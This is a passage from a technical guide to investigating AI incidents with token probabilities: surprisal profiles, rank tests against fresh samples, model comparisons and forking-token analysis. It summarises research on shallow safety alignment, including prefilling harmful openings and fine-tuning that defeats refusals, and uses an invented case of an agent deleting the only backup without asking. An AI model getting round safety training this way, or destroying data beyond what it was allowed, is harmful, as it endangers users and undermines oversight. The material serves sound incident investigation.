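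$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \big(-\log p_t(y_t)\big) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} H_t \;\to\; 0$$

The main assumption is that every token the software can draw has a probability above some fixed minimum, such as $10^{-10}$, which limits how large any surprisal can be. The tokens can depend on each other in any way. Given the text so far, the next token's surprisal equals its entropy on average. The excess, meaning surprisal minus entropy, therefore averages zero at each step whatever happened before, so the excesses are uncorrelated and their variances add. Because each surprisal is bounded, the variance of the sum grows at most in proportion to $n$. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, so the variance of the average shrinks towards zero.

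Under the theorem, replies to the same prompt can still have different average surprisals. For example, if one reply were a table of figures with an entropy of 0.2 nats per token and another a poem with 1.2, each would have an average surprisal close to its own entropy.

It also requires that the tokens came from the distribution the investigator uses to calculate the entropy. If every position had the three probabilities from the backup example and the operator sampled at temperature 0.5, the average surprisal under the raw distribution would be 0.49 nats, compared with a raw entropy of 0.68 nats. An ordinary 300-token reply would then have about 60 nats less surprisal than expected, and its predictability would wrongly look suspicious.

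Mudireddy and colleagues tested the result by generating texts of up to 512 tokens with GPT-2 and up to 10,240 with Llama 3.1 8B. In the examples they plot, average surprisal stayed within two standard deviations of the average entropy, even when the text was repetitive or ungrammatical. When Llama scored a magazine article and a text written by ChatGPT, the average surprisal was several standard deviations above the average entropy. For excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*, which the model had memorized, it was several standard deviations below.

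### Why the most probable output is unusual

The most probable output is a poor comparison for the logged output because it is usually not typical. With the coin, the most probable sequence is 100 heads, which almost never occurs.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, searched for the single most probable reply of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 to each of 1,000 instructions. That reply was empty for 70.7 percent of the instructions. The figures were 16 percent for Alpaca and 7.7 percent for Guanaco, two versions of the model trained to follow instructions. The most probable reply was empty more often when the instruction called for a longer answer. An empty reply consists of only the end-of-turn token, so even at a probability of one in a million it is far more probable than any particular 300-token answer.

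Yoshida and colleagues show that this would happen even with a perfectly trained model. Suppose a scientific paper could have any of $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, and a small share of the training examples contain one of ten useless texts instead. If that share exceeds $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$, one of the useless texts is the most probable output. A model that reproduced these frequencies would still almost never write any of the useless texts.

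The same effect makes refusals a poor baseline. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request once in 100 tries, always with the same short sentence, and otherwise complies with one of many 300-token answers, each with a probability of about $10^{-65}$. The refusal is $10^{63}$ times more probable than the logged answer, although the model complies 99 percent of the time.

A logged output should therefore be compared with what the model normally produces in that context. Three practical ways to do this are to use its surprisal per token, its distance from the expected score, and its rank among fresh samples.

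### Surprisal per token and perplexity

Dividing the total surprisal by the number of tokens removes most of the effect of length. The exponential of this average is the perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_t(y_t)\Big)$$

The 300-token reply at 0.5 nats per token has a perplexity of 1.65. "Delete the backup now" has 5.27 nats over five tokens, or 1.05 per token, for a perplexity of 2.9. The short reply has a far higher total probability, but its tokens are less predictable on average.

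Perplexity is easy to calculate and useful for comparing similar texts, but an investigator can't tell whether a value is high without a reference. A perplexity of 2.2 would be normal for the chat-tuned model's stories in the table above but unusual for an exam answer.

Length still affects the average surprisal per token. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually falls as a reply gets longer, probably because each new token narrows what can follow. Short replies therefore tend to have a higher average surprisal than long ones, so the fairest comparison is over the same number of tokens. Averages over a few tokens are also unstable. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) used a language model to score 925 Reddit stories, and the surprisal per token varied much less among the longer ones.

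Averaging can hide the token an investigator is looking for. A one-in-a-million token has a surprisal of 13.8 nats, but in a 300-token reply it raises the average by only 0.046 nats. To find such a token, an investigator needs the surprisal at each position, which the next section covers.

### Distance from the expected score

An investigator can correct for the kind of text by comparing the logged score with the score expected from the entropies along that same text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) introduced this measure for detecting machine-written text. With the logged text's own distributions, it is

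$$z = \frac{\sum_t \log p_t(y_t) + \sum_t H_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \sum_v p_t(v)\,(\log p_t(v))^2 - H_t^2$$

The numerator is the score minus the expected score, $-\sum_t H_t$. The denominator is the score's standard deviation. A negative $z$ means the output was less probable than expected. The calculation needs the full distribution at every position, which the forward pass that produces the score already computes. For proprietary models that don't provide the full distribution, *Glimpse* (2024) estimates it.

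Suppose that the entropies of a 300-token reply add up to 150 nats, the standard deviation is 15 nats and the logged score is −171. The score is 21 nats below the expected −150, so $z$ is −21/15, or −1.4, which is unremarkable. Yet the reply's probability is about $10^{-74}$, over a billion times lower than that of a reply with the expected score, so comparing raw probabilities would make an ordinary reply look very unusual.

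Correcting for entropy removes some of the variation that comes from the text itself. *Fast-DetectGPT* found that this correction reduced the standard deviation of token log-probabilities from 2.19 to 1.63 in news texts written by ChatGPT.

A bell curve is unreliable for short outputs. The first token of the backup reply had an entropy of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.62, so "Delete", with a surprisal of 3.91, is 5.2 standard deviations above the mean. A bell curve would give that a probability of about one in ten million, but the model writes "Delete" once in 50 tries. Chebyshev's inequality gives a safer limit because it holds for a distribution of any shape. At most $1/k^2$ of outcomes are $k$ or more standard deviations from the mean, which is 3.7 percent here.

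Even that limit is less certain for longer outputs, because the standard deviation is calculated along the logged text and would differ for another reply. Mudireddy and colleagues justify using this standard deviation with an informal argument, and leave a bell-curve version of their theorem to future work. An investigator can avoid relying on either by calculating $z$ for fresh samples and seeing how widely it varies.

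$z$ can also mislead when comparing outputs of different lengths. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) rewrites the numerator as the length times the average gap between entropy and surprisal. For text the model sampled itself, positive and negative gaps largely cancel, and $z$ stays near zero at any length. For text from another source, the gap tends to persist, so $z$ moves further from zero as the text gets longer. If each token has 0.1 nats more surprisal than expected and a standard deviation of 0.87, $z$ is about −1.2 after 100 tokens and −3.7 after 1,000, even though the text is equally unusual per token. The average gap per token, which *When Less is More* (2026) calls the Entropy Gap Score, is a better way to compare how unusual such outputs are.

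### Rank among fresh samples

The most reliable comparison is with the model's own replies. The investigator restores the original context and settings, generates $m$ new replies, scores them the same way as the logged reply, and checks where the logged reply's score falls among theirs. This method requires no assumptions about entropy or bell curves.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, used ranks to check whether a provider was really serving the model it advertised. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, extended the idea to long conversations. Let $a$ be the number of samples that score lower than the logged output, and $b$ the number with exactly the same score. Tian calculates

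$$u = \frac{a + V\,(b+1)}{m+1}$$

where $V$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the logged output came from the same distribution as the samples, it is equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ places, so $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. This is true for any way of scoring the text. A value near 0 means that the logged output was less probable than nearly all the samples.

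Here is an example with invented numbers. The logged reply is 420 tokens long, and the investigator has generated nine more from the same context and settings:

| Reply | Tokens | Total surprisal | Surprisal per token | Surprisal of first 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 120 | 74 | 0.62 | 63 |
| Sample 2 | 180 | 99 | 0.55 | 58 |
| Sample 3 | 210 | 130 | 0.62 | 66 |
| Sample 4 | 240 | 125 | 0.52 | 57 |
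| Sample 5 | 260 | 151 | 0.58 | 64 |
| Sample 6 | 290 | 139 | 0.48 | 52 |
| Sample 7 | 300 | 153 | 0.51 | 55 |
| Sample 8 | 310 | 164 | 0.53 | 61 |
| Sample 9 | 340 | 177 | 0.52 | 59 |
| **Logged reply** | **420** | **206** | **0.49** | **60** |

The logged reply has the highest total surprisal of the ten, so it is the least probable, but its surprisal per token is the second lowest. Over the first 100 tokens, four samples have higher surprisal and five have lower, so $u$ is between 0.4 and 0.5 and the reply looks ordinary.

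All three rankings are valid, but they measure different things. The total mostly reflects that this reply is the longest. The average per token is low partly because later tokens tend to be more predictable. Cutting every reply at the same point removes both effects, and Zhu and colleagues limited replies to 30 tokens when they compared ways of scoring. This leaves out everything after the cutoff, so the investigator should try several cutoffs, or generate enough samples to compare the logged reply only with others of about the same length. If a sample ends before the cutoff, it is better to choose an earlier cutoff than to discard the sample, which would bias the comparison towards longer replies.

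The samples must have the same conversation history as the logged reply. Tian tested nine models with prompts such as a request for a random digit, and set the alarm threshold using fresh conversations. In long conversations, that threshold wrongly flagged the genuine Claude Sonnet in 28 percent of sessions and the genuine Gemma-3-27B in every session. Gemma usually chose 3 in a fresh conversation and 7 in a long one.

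The number of samples limits how strong the evidence can be. With nine samples, even a reply that always ranked last would have only a 10 percent chance of giving a $u$ of 0.01 or less. With 99 samples, it would always give one. For an agent's transcript, the investigator can also rank each turn among samples generated from the history at that point and combine the results. Tian adds up $-2\log u$ over the turns and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per turn. For instance, four turns with values of 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.1 give a total of 16.2, just above the 5 percent threshold of 15.5, although no single turn is significant at that level.

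The meaning of a low rank also depends on how the incident was found. If a monitoring system flagged the reply for its high surprisal, a low rank is expected, because the system would pick out an unusual reply even from ordinary traffic.

### Unusual is not the same as harmful

All these comparisons detect unusual text, but harmful text isn't always unusual. Once a model has agreed to a dangerous request, the rest of its reply can be as predictable as any other set of instructions. Suppose the model opens by agreeing, with a probability of 0.03, and then gives 300 tokens of instructions with normal surprisal. The opening adds about 3.5 nats to the total surprisal. With a standard deviation of 15 nats, that moves $z$ by only about 0.2.

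A harmless reply can also look very rare. If the soup recipe contains four odd spellings with a surprisal of 12 nats each, they add 48 nats and move $z$ by about three standard deviations. An investigator who searched the logs for the most unusual outputs would then find the recipe before the dangerous instructions.

A logged reply can get a middling rank because the model nearly always gives the same harmful advice in that context. This would be the case if all nine fresh samples in the example also recommended deleting the only backup. The investigator therefore has to read the samples as well as rank them, and count how many are harmful, whatever their wording.

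## Which tokens make the output improbable?

In the backup example, the first token accounts for 3.91 of the reply's 5.27 nats of surprisal. To find such tokens in a longer output, an investigator can make a surprisal profile, a list or plot of the surprisal at each token position. The scoring pass has already produced these values.

### What to record at each position

Surprisal alone doesn't show what else the model might have written, so three more things are worth recording at each position: the entropy of the distribution, the rank of the chosen token (1 for the most probable) and the main alternatives with their probabilities. All of them come from the same row of logits as the surprisal. Computing them during the scoring pass and discarding the rest of the row is easier than saving whole rows, which would take 640 megabytes for a 10,000-token transcript with Llama 1's 32,000 logits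 at two bytes each.

Here is the profile of the backup reply, with invented alternatives for the last four tokens:

| Token | Surprisal (nats) | Entropy (nats) | Surprisal minus entropy | Rank | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Delete" | 3.91 | 0.68 | 3.23 | 3 | "Keep" 0.70, "Check" 0.28 |
| " the" | 0.51 | 0.90 | −0.39 | 1 | " old" 0.30, " any" 0.10 |
| " backup" | 0.11 | 0.39 | −0.28 | 1 | " logs" 0.07, " cache" 0.03 |
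| " now" | 0.69 | 1.03 | −0.34 | 1 | " files" 0.30, " from" 0.20 |
| end-of-turn | 0.05 | 0.23 | −0.18 | 1 | " that" 0.03, " and" 0.02 |

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) is an early tool for viewing text this way. It colors a word green if the word ranks in the model's top 10 predictions, yellow if it ranks in the top 100, red if it ranks in the top 1,000, and purple otherwise. Hovering over a word shows the five most likely words at that position. The tool was designed to help people recognize machine-written text, and the colors raised the accuracy of 35 students from 54 to 72 percent.

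In their results, human-written text contained words outside GPT-2's top 100 predictions about 2.4 times as often as generated text did. If part of a logged output contains many low-ranked tokens, the model may not have written that part, or the log may be missing some of the context.

### An unlikely choice or an open one?

A token can have high surprisal because the model strongly favored other tokens or because many tokens were about equally likely. The excess, which is surprisal minus entropy, distinguishes the two cases.

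Suppose an assistant has to invent a name for a test account, and the model gives fifty names a probability of 0.02 each. Whichever name the software draws has a surprisal of 3.91 nats, the same as "Delete". But the entropy is also 3.91 nats because all fifty names are equally likely, so the excess is zero. At "Delete" the entropy is only 0.68 nats, which leaves an excess of 3.23 nats.

An excess of 3.23 nats does not correspond to fixed odds. To measure how unusual a choice was, the investigator can add up the probabilities of every token that was no more likely than the chosen one. The total is 0.02 for "Delete" and 1 for any of the fifty names. When the software samples from the distribution, the chance of getting a total of 0.02 or less is at most 0.02. The average number of such tokens is therefore at most 0.1 in a five-token reply and at most six in a 300-token reply. One token like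 "Delete" is therefore notable in a very short reply but ordinary in a long one.

### How common open choices are

The next token is nearly certain at most positions in a model's reasoning. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy at more than a million positions in Qwen3-8B's responses to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, sampled at temperature 1. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.64 percent of positions and above 0.672 nats at only 20 percent. The words with the highest average entropy were mostly connectives and openings such as "however", "because", "wait" and "suppose", which set the direction of the next step. Word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions had the lowest. Surprisal in reasoning therefore tends to stay low for long stretches, with most of the total coming from a minority of positions.

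Wang and colleagues also tested whether the high-entropy positions matter. Lowering the temperature only at those positions hurt the model's scores much more than lowering it only at the others. They then trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and updated the weights using only the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy. Qwen3-32B scored 63.5 percent on AIME 2024 when trained this way, compared with 55.8 percent when trained on all the tokens. Qwen3-8B scored about the same either way, and the researchers call their results for a Llama model less convincing.

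They call these high-entropy tokens "forking tokens". In incident investigations, the term has a stricter meaning. Replacing a forking token with a plausible alternative must sharply change the outcome distribution, which is how often each final outcome occurs when generation is repeated many times from that point. The two definitions can pick out different tokens. In the backup reply, "Delete", " the" and " now" all have an entropy above 0.672 (a cutoff that comes from a different model). The entropy is highest at " now", but writing " files" there would hardly have changed the advice, while writing "Keep" instead of "Delete" would have saved the data.

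Wang and colleagues point out that entropy is a property of the distribution and doesn't depend on which token the software draws. The first position would have an entropy of 0.68 even if the assistant had said "Keep".

### How to read a peak

The alternatives at a peak, together with the tokens around it, usually show what kind of choice it was:

| What the peak may mark | Typical alternatives | What to check |
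|---|---|---|
| A choice between refusing and complying | "Sorry" or "I" where the log has "Sure" or "Here" | Whether the reply goes on to comply |
| A rare name | Many other names, each with a low probability | Whether the name was already in the context |
| A typing error copied from the user | The correct spelling | Whether the user's message has the same error |
| A change of topic | Ways to continue the old topic or end the reply | Whether surprisal falls again once the new topic is clear |
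| A tokenization artefact | A token that spells more or less of the same word | The surprisal of the whole word |

Rare names are misleading because a model's surprisal depends on how common a word is as well as on how likely the event is. *Shades of Zero* (2025), which compares the surprisal of probable, improbable and impossible events, notes that word frequency can distort such comparisons. Suppose an agent emails a confidential file to someone called Xanthippe. A surprisal peak on her name may reflect only that the name is rare. But if her name was already in the context, the model could have copied it easily, so a peak there is better evidence that she was an unlikely recipient.

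A copied typing error can produce a peak in a harmless place. If a user writes "databse" and the assistant repeats it, the model may have assigned a much higher probability to the correct spelling. The peak will be even higher if someone corrected the user's message before it was logged, because the reconstructed context then no longer contains the misspelling.

Tokenization can make one word look like two choices. If the model wrote "Delete" as De+lete, the profile has a peak of 6.91 nats at "De" and 0.69 at "lete". Their total is about 3.7 nats more than the surprisal of the usual single token, and the difference is unrelated to the advice. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing the units of analysis explicitly and treating tokenization as an implementation detail. For an agent's log, a sensible unit might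 be a word, a file path or a whole command.

### Comparing two models token by token

A peak in one model's profile doesn't show whether training, a recent update or an instruction made the token more or less likely. For that, the investigator needs a comparison profile. They score the same output a second time under another model, such as an earlier version, and take the difference at each token. If $p$ is the distribution from the model in the incident and $q$ is the one from the comparison model, the difference is

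$$\Delta_t = \log p_t(y_t) - \log q_t(y_t)$$

A positive value means the model in the incident gave the logged token a higher probability than the other model did. The per-token differences add up to the difference between the two models' total scores, so the profile shows exactly which tokens account for it.

The second option is to compare the whole distributions with the KL divergence at each position:

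$$D_t = \sum_v p_t(v) \log \frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

Because $D_t$ includes tokens that the software didn't draw, it can reveal a change in the model's token probabilities that happened not to affect this output. But it weights each token by its probability, so it can stay small even when a rare and dangerous token becomes much more likely.

Suppose an earlier version of the assistant gave "Keep" a probability of 0.60, "Check" 0.399 and "Delete" 0.001. The update made "Delete" twenty times as likely, so $\Delta_t$ is 3.00 nats. If the probabilities of the other four tokens are unchanged, the probability of the exact reply rose from one in 3,900 to one in 195. The KL divergence at the first position is only 0.07, so an investigator who looked only at KL could easily miss the change.

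Some researchers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which is the average of the KL divergences from $p$ and from $q$ to the midpoint of the two:

$$\text{JS}_t = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_v p_t(v) \log \frac{p_t(v)}{m_t(v)} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_v q_t(v) \log \frac{q_t(v)}{m_t(v)}, \qquad m_t = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_t + q_t)$$

It is never more than $\log 2$, or 0.69, and it still works when truncation gives some tokens zero probability. *Rebellious Student* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, treats any position above 0.1 as one where training substantially changed the model's predictions. The value at "Delete" in the backup example is about 0.012, so that cutoff would also miss it.

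Both models must use the same tokenizer for a token-by-token comparison. If they don't, the investigator can compare totals for whole words. It is also best to run both models with the same software and numerical precision.

### What safety training changes

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training had mainly changed models' predictions for the first few tokens of a reply. They used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to write harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. They then ran those answers, by teacher forcing, through two pairs of models, each made up of a base model and its safety-trained version: Llama-2-7B with Llama-2-7B-Chat, and Gemma-7B with Gemma-7B-IT. In both pairs, the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions was much higher over the first few tokens than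 later in the answer.

A base model will also usually refuse if someone writes the start of a refusal for it. Without a supplied opening, base Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6 percent of the instructions and base Gemma-7B to 85.4 percent. Starting every reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the rates to 2.1 and 1.0 percent. Training can therefore make a model look safe simply by making such openings very likely. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of cases.

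Conversely, when Qi and colleagues started Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued with harmful content 42.1 percent of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0 percent. Further training on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal reduced these rates to 2.8 and 4.5 percent. It also raised the KL divergence from the base model over the later tokens.

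For a model with this kind of training, surprisal should peak at the opening of a harmful reply and then fall to ordinary levels. The low surprisal of the later tokens doesn't mean the model was generally likely to give such instructions, because those tokens are conditioned on an opening it rarely produced.

The opening of the output is also worth checking if someone fine-tuned the model (trained it further on their own data) before the incident. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and six training steps raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. Its next-token probabilities changed most at the first few tokens. An investigator could look for the same pattern by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning.

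### Does this hold for newer models?

The pattern has appeared in newer models, but developers can train a model so that the main change comes later in the reply or extends through all of it.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation for the original finding. They measured the probabilities that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to the tokens of 256 refusals and 256 harmful replies. In both kinds of text, the average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then leveled off. Training changes a model most where it predicts the target text badly. Since a base model can already continue a refusal quite well, most of the learning happens at the opening. The result also means some surprisal at the start of a reply is normal, whether or not the reply is harmful. An investigator should therefore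 compare an opening peak with the entropy at the same position, or with the openings of fresh samples.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, scored replies to 500 harmful requests under Qwen3-0.6B with and without a prompt that told it to be safe. The divergence between the two conditions was highest within the first 10 tokens and faded after the 30th. Large differences occurred at "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", but also at formatting marks such as the asterisks that begin a bold heading, so a choice to comply can show up at a formatting token. An incident investigator can run the same test by scoring the logged output with and without one suspicious instruction.

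*A2D* (2025) adapts the test to diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of a reply in any order, not just left to right. The divergence between the safety-trained and base versions was again highest in the early steps.

Behavioral tests of some larger models are consistent with this. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that models refused much less often once a harmful reply was under way. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25 percent of the time after 100 harmful tokens. But the study measured refusals, not token probabilities. A KL comparison needs the full distributions of both versions of a model, which outsiders can get only for open-weight models.

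A model that reasons about a request before answering may make its decision later. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess the conversation and then write a token that records its decision. The divergence between its safety-trained and unsafe versions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision token and then faded. Both versions also differed sharply from the base model at the first token, because the base model started answering immediately instead of writing an assessment. A comparison with a base model can therefore reflect a change of format that has little to do with safety.

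Other training methods affect the whole reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of 200 unsafe replies. Across three models, training in stages gave about three times the total suppression of a standard method. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a high KL divergence from the base model throughout replies to safety-related prompts and a very low one on general prompts.

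Training for other purposes leaves a different pattern. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained in mathematical reasoning by reinforcement learning. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base model's next-token distribution and the trained version's was close to zero at more than 83 percent of positions for one version and more than 98 percent for the other. On average, the divergence was highest near the start of the reply and rose slightly again near the end, but individual replies had large changes at scattered positions throughout, including some where the base model had been confident. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers changed far more positions. An investigator should therefore compare the models over the whole transcript, including the reasoning, and not only at the opening.

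### Improbable tokens and harmful ones

A surprisal profile shows which tokens were unlikely, but a more likely token may have caused the harm. In the variant of the backup example where the model first reasons its way to deleting the backup, "Delete" has a surprisal of only 0.03 nats. The largest peak in the reply is at " now", which did no damage. The mistake happened somewhere in the reasoning, perhaps where the model called the backup "old", a word that may have had a probability of 0.3 and so a surprisal of only 1.2 nats. A misspelled server name elsewhere in the reasoning could have a surprisal of 10 nats and no effect.

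Comparison profiles have the same limitation. *Sparse but Critical* had to swap tokens between the two models during generation to test whether the changed positions were responsible for the better mathematics scores. Putting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers recovered the gains, and the reverse swap removed them. An investigator likewise has to change a token and let the model continue before concluding that the original token led to the harm.

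## At which token did the harmful outcome become likely?

An investigator can cut off the logged output at some point, have the model continue from there many times, and count how often the harm still happens. If it happens in 3 percent of continuations that start just before a certain token and 71 percent of those that start just after it, the harmful outcome probably became likely at that token.

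### The outcome distribution

For the backup incident, the outcome distribution might be the shares of continuations in which the model deletes the backup without asking, asks first, or leaves the backup alone. Replacing a forking token with a plausible alternative would sharply change these shares.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a method for finding such tokens. Applied to an incident, it works as follows:

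1. Take the logged output as the base path.
2. At each position, list the tokens to which the model gave a probability of at least 5 percent, up to a maximum of ten.
3. Append each listed token to the text before it and sample a batch of continuations. Bigelow and colleagues used 30 per token.
4. Classify the outcome of every continuation. They had a second language model extract the final answer.
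5. Average the results over the listed tokens, weighting each token by its probability.
6. Look for positions where the outcome distribution changes abruptly.

Let $v$ be a token the model could write at position $t$, and let $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(S)}$ be the continuations sampled after it. $R$ is a list with a 1 for the outcome that occurred and a 0 for every other. The outcome distributions after $v$ and before the choice of token are

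$$o_{t,v} \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} R\big(y_{<t}, v, z^{(s)}\big), \qquad o_t = \sum_v p(v \mid c, y_{<t})\; o_{t,v}$$

The 2024 paper also weights each continuation by its probability. This is correct when summing over every possible continuation, but sampled continuations already occur in proportion to their probability, so a plain count is enough.

For step 6, Bigelow and colleagues reduced each distribution to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the reply. They then fitted a statistical model that divides the series into straight segments and estimates how likely a break is at each token. They counted a reply as having a change point if the evidence favored at least one break by more than nine to one. An investigator who cares about only one outcome can just plot that outcome's share.

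### An invented log

Suppose that an agent has to free up space on a full server and deletes the only backup. Its reasoning before the command is four sentences long, and the investigator samples 1,000 continuations after each sentence, with the decoding settings from the incident:

| Last sentence kept from the log | Continuations that delete the backup |
|---|---|
| "The disk is 96 percent full." | 2% |
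| "The largest folder is the backup." | 3% |
| "The backup is obsolete." | 71% |
| "I can delete it without asking." | 98% |

The turn is in the third sentence. To find the token, the investigator samples from positions inside that sentence and finds that the share is still 3 percent after "The backup is". The model's options there are:

| Next token | Probability | Harmful share after it | Contribution to the share before it |
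|---|---|---|---|
| " large" | 0.60 | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| " from" | 0.36 | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| " obsolete" | 0.04 | 71% | 2.84% |

So " obsolete" is the forking token. Almost all of the earlier 3 percent came from runs in which the model went on to write it.

The 5 percent cutoff would have caused an error here because it excludes " obsolete". The remaining tokens give a harmful share of about 0.16 percent before the fork instead of 3 percent. Bigelow and colleagues used greedy replies as their base paths, so the token on the path was always the model's most likely one, but a sampled log can contain much less likely tokens. The investigator should always include the logged token, or skip the list and sample directly from the text before that token, which draws every token according to its probability.

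The formula for $o_t$ also connects forks to surprisal. The harmful share before a token is an average over all the tokens the model could write, so it is at least the logged token's probability times the harmful share after that token. Rearranged, with $o$ now standing for the harmful share alone,

$$p(y_t \mid c, y_{<t}) \leq \frac{o_t}{o_{t+1}}$$

A token that raises the share from 3 to 71 percent can therefore have a probability of at most 4.2 percent, or a surprisal of at least 3.2 nats. If a single token made an unlikely harm likely, it must have high surprisal, although many harmless tokens may too. A token that raises the share from 71 to 98 percent can have a probability as high as 72 percent, so it may not stand out in the surprisal profile.

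The share of continuations that end in harm always reaches 100 percent by the end of a harmful log, so the investigator learns only from where it rises and how abruptly. If the share is already 95 percent before the first token, the cause is in the context rather than in any token of the output.

### Results for GPT-3.5

Bigelow and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5, a now-obsolete OpenAI model, using seven tasks with about 30 questions each. Sampling for one question took about a million tokens and cost about $2.

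| Task | Replies with at least one change point | Average survival to the end of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a coin through several flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
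| Short stories with a choice of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

With 30 questions, the standard error of the 63 percent figure is about 9 percentage points. The rates also varied so much between tasks that they are a poor guide to how often a current agent's transcript would contain a fork.

Some forks were easy to understand. One question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model named Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. After that, nearly all continuations gave Mia Sara as the answer. Other forks were at tokens that look trivial. In a problem about electricity use, the most likely answer was wrong either way, but it was $3,528 if the model wrote an opening parenthesis after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by".

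The survival column in the table measures something else. A change point can appear only where the token on the base path shifted the outcome, but the software might also have drawn an alternative that would have changed it. Bigelow and colleagues define the hazard at a position as the total probability of all such alternatives:

$$h(t) = \sum_v p(v \mid c, y_{<t})\; \mathbf{1}\big[d(o_{t,v},\, o_{t,y_t}) > \epsilon\big]$$

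Here $d$ is the distance between two outcome distributions, and the bracket counts as 1 if it exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$ and as 0 otherwise. The table uses a threshold of 0.6. Survival is the probability of avoiding all these alternatives up to position $t$, so the correct formula is

$$S(t) = \prod_{t'=1}^{t} \big(1 - h(t')\big)$$

The paper instead prints $S(t) = 1 - \prod_{t'} h(t')$, and the conference version of *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* has the same formula. This can't be right, because the result rises with every further token, whereas survival can only stay level or fall. With hazards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 at three positions, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.648, but the printed formula gives 0.998. The paper's plots show survival falling, so this is probably a misprint and not an error in the results.

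The coin task had no change points but an average survival of only 0.20, and across all the replies Bigelow and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two measures. An investigator who wants to know where the likely outcome of the logged run changed needs the change points. Survival helps estimate how easily the run could have ended differently.

### When the deciding token was the likeliest one

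On one physics question, GPT-3.5 wrote an equation that works out to 8.9, the correct answer. When it went on to state the result, it gave the token "9" a probability of 54 percent and "8" 29 percent. Greedy decoding took "9", the model completed it as 9.8, and the outcome distribution became concentrated on that wrong answer.

A surprisal profile would miss this fork. The token "9" was the model's first choice, with a surprisal of 0.62 nats. The entropy at that position was at least 0.99 nats, so surprisal minus entropy was negative and would not flag the token either. This fits the inequality above, because the wrong answer already had a probability of about one half before the token.

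*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes similar cases in a small Llama model. In one of three school mathematics problems, the model's most likely next token after "There are 4 friends" was a comma, and the solution that followed left out the birthday host. When the researchers weakened the model's built-in bias toward common tokens, the model produced "invited" instead and reached the right answer. But they changed the model as well as the token, and they present the three problems as illustrations rather than proof that the token caused the error.

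Bigelow and colleagues also checked whether forks are just improbable tokens. They found only a slight positive correlation between a token's probability and the probability of a change point there. But their greedy base paths contain only the model's most probable token at each step, so this is weak evidence about logs sampled at ordinary temperatures, where a rare harm can become likely only through improbable tokens.

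The token that carries out the harm is usually a poor candidate for the token at which the harm became likely. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined a language model that judged evidence by writing out its reasoning and then a verdict. Across 279 responses, the verdict word always had a probability of at least 0.99998, because the model had already stated its conclusion in the reasoning. The delete command in an agent's log may be just as predictable from the text before it.

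### How many samples does it take?

Sampling noise can look like a fork. If the investigator samples $S$ continuations directly from a point where the true harmful share is $o$, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{o(1-o)/S}$:

| True harmful share | 30 samples | 200 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.1 points | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 9.1 points | 3.5 points | 1.6 points |

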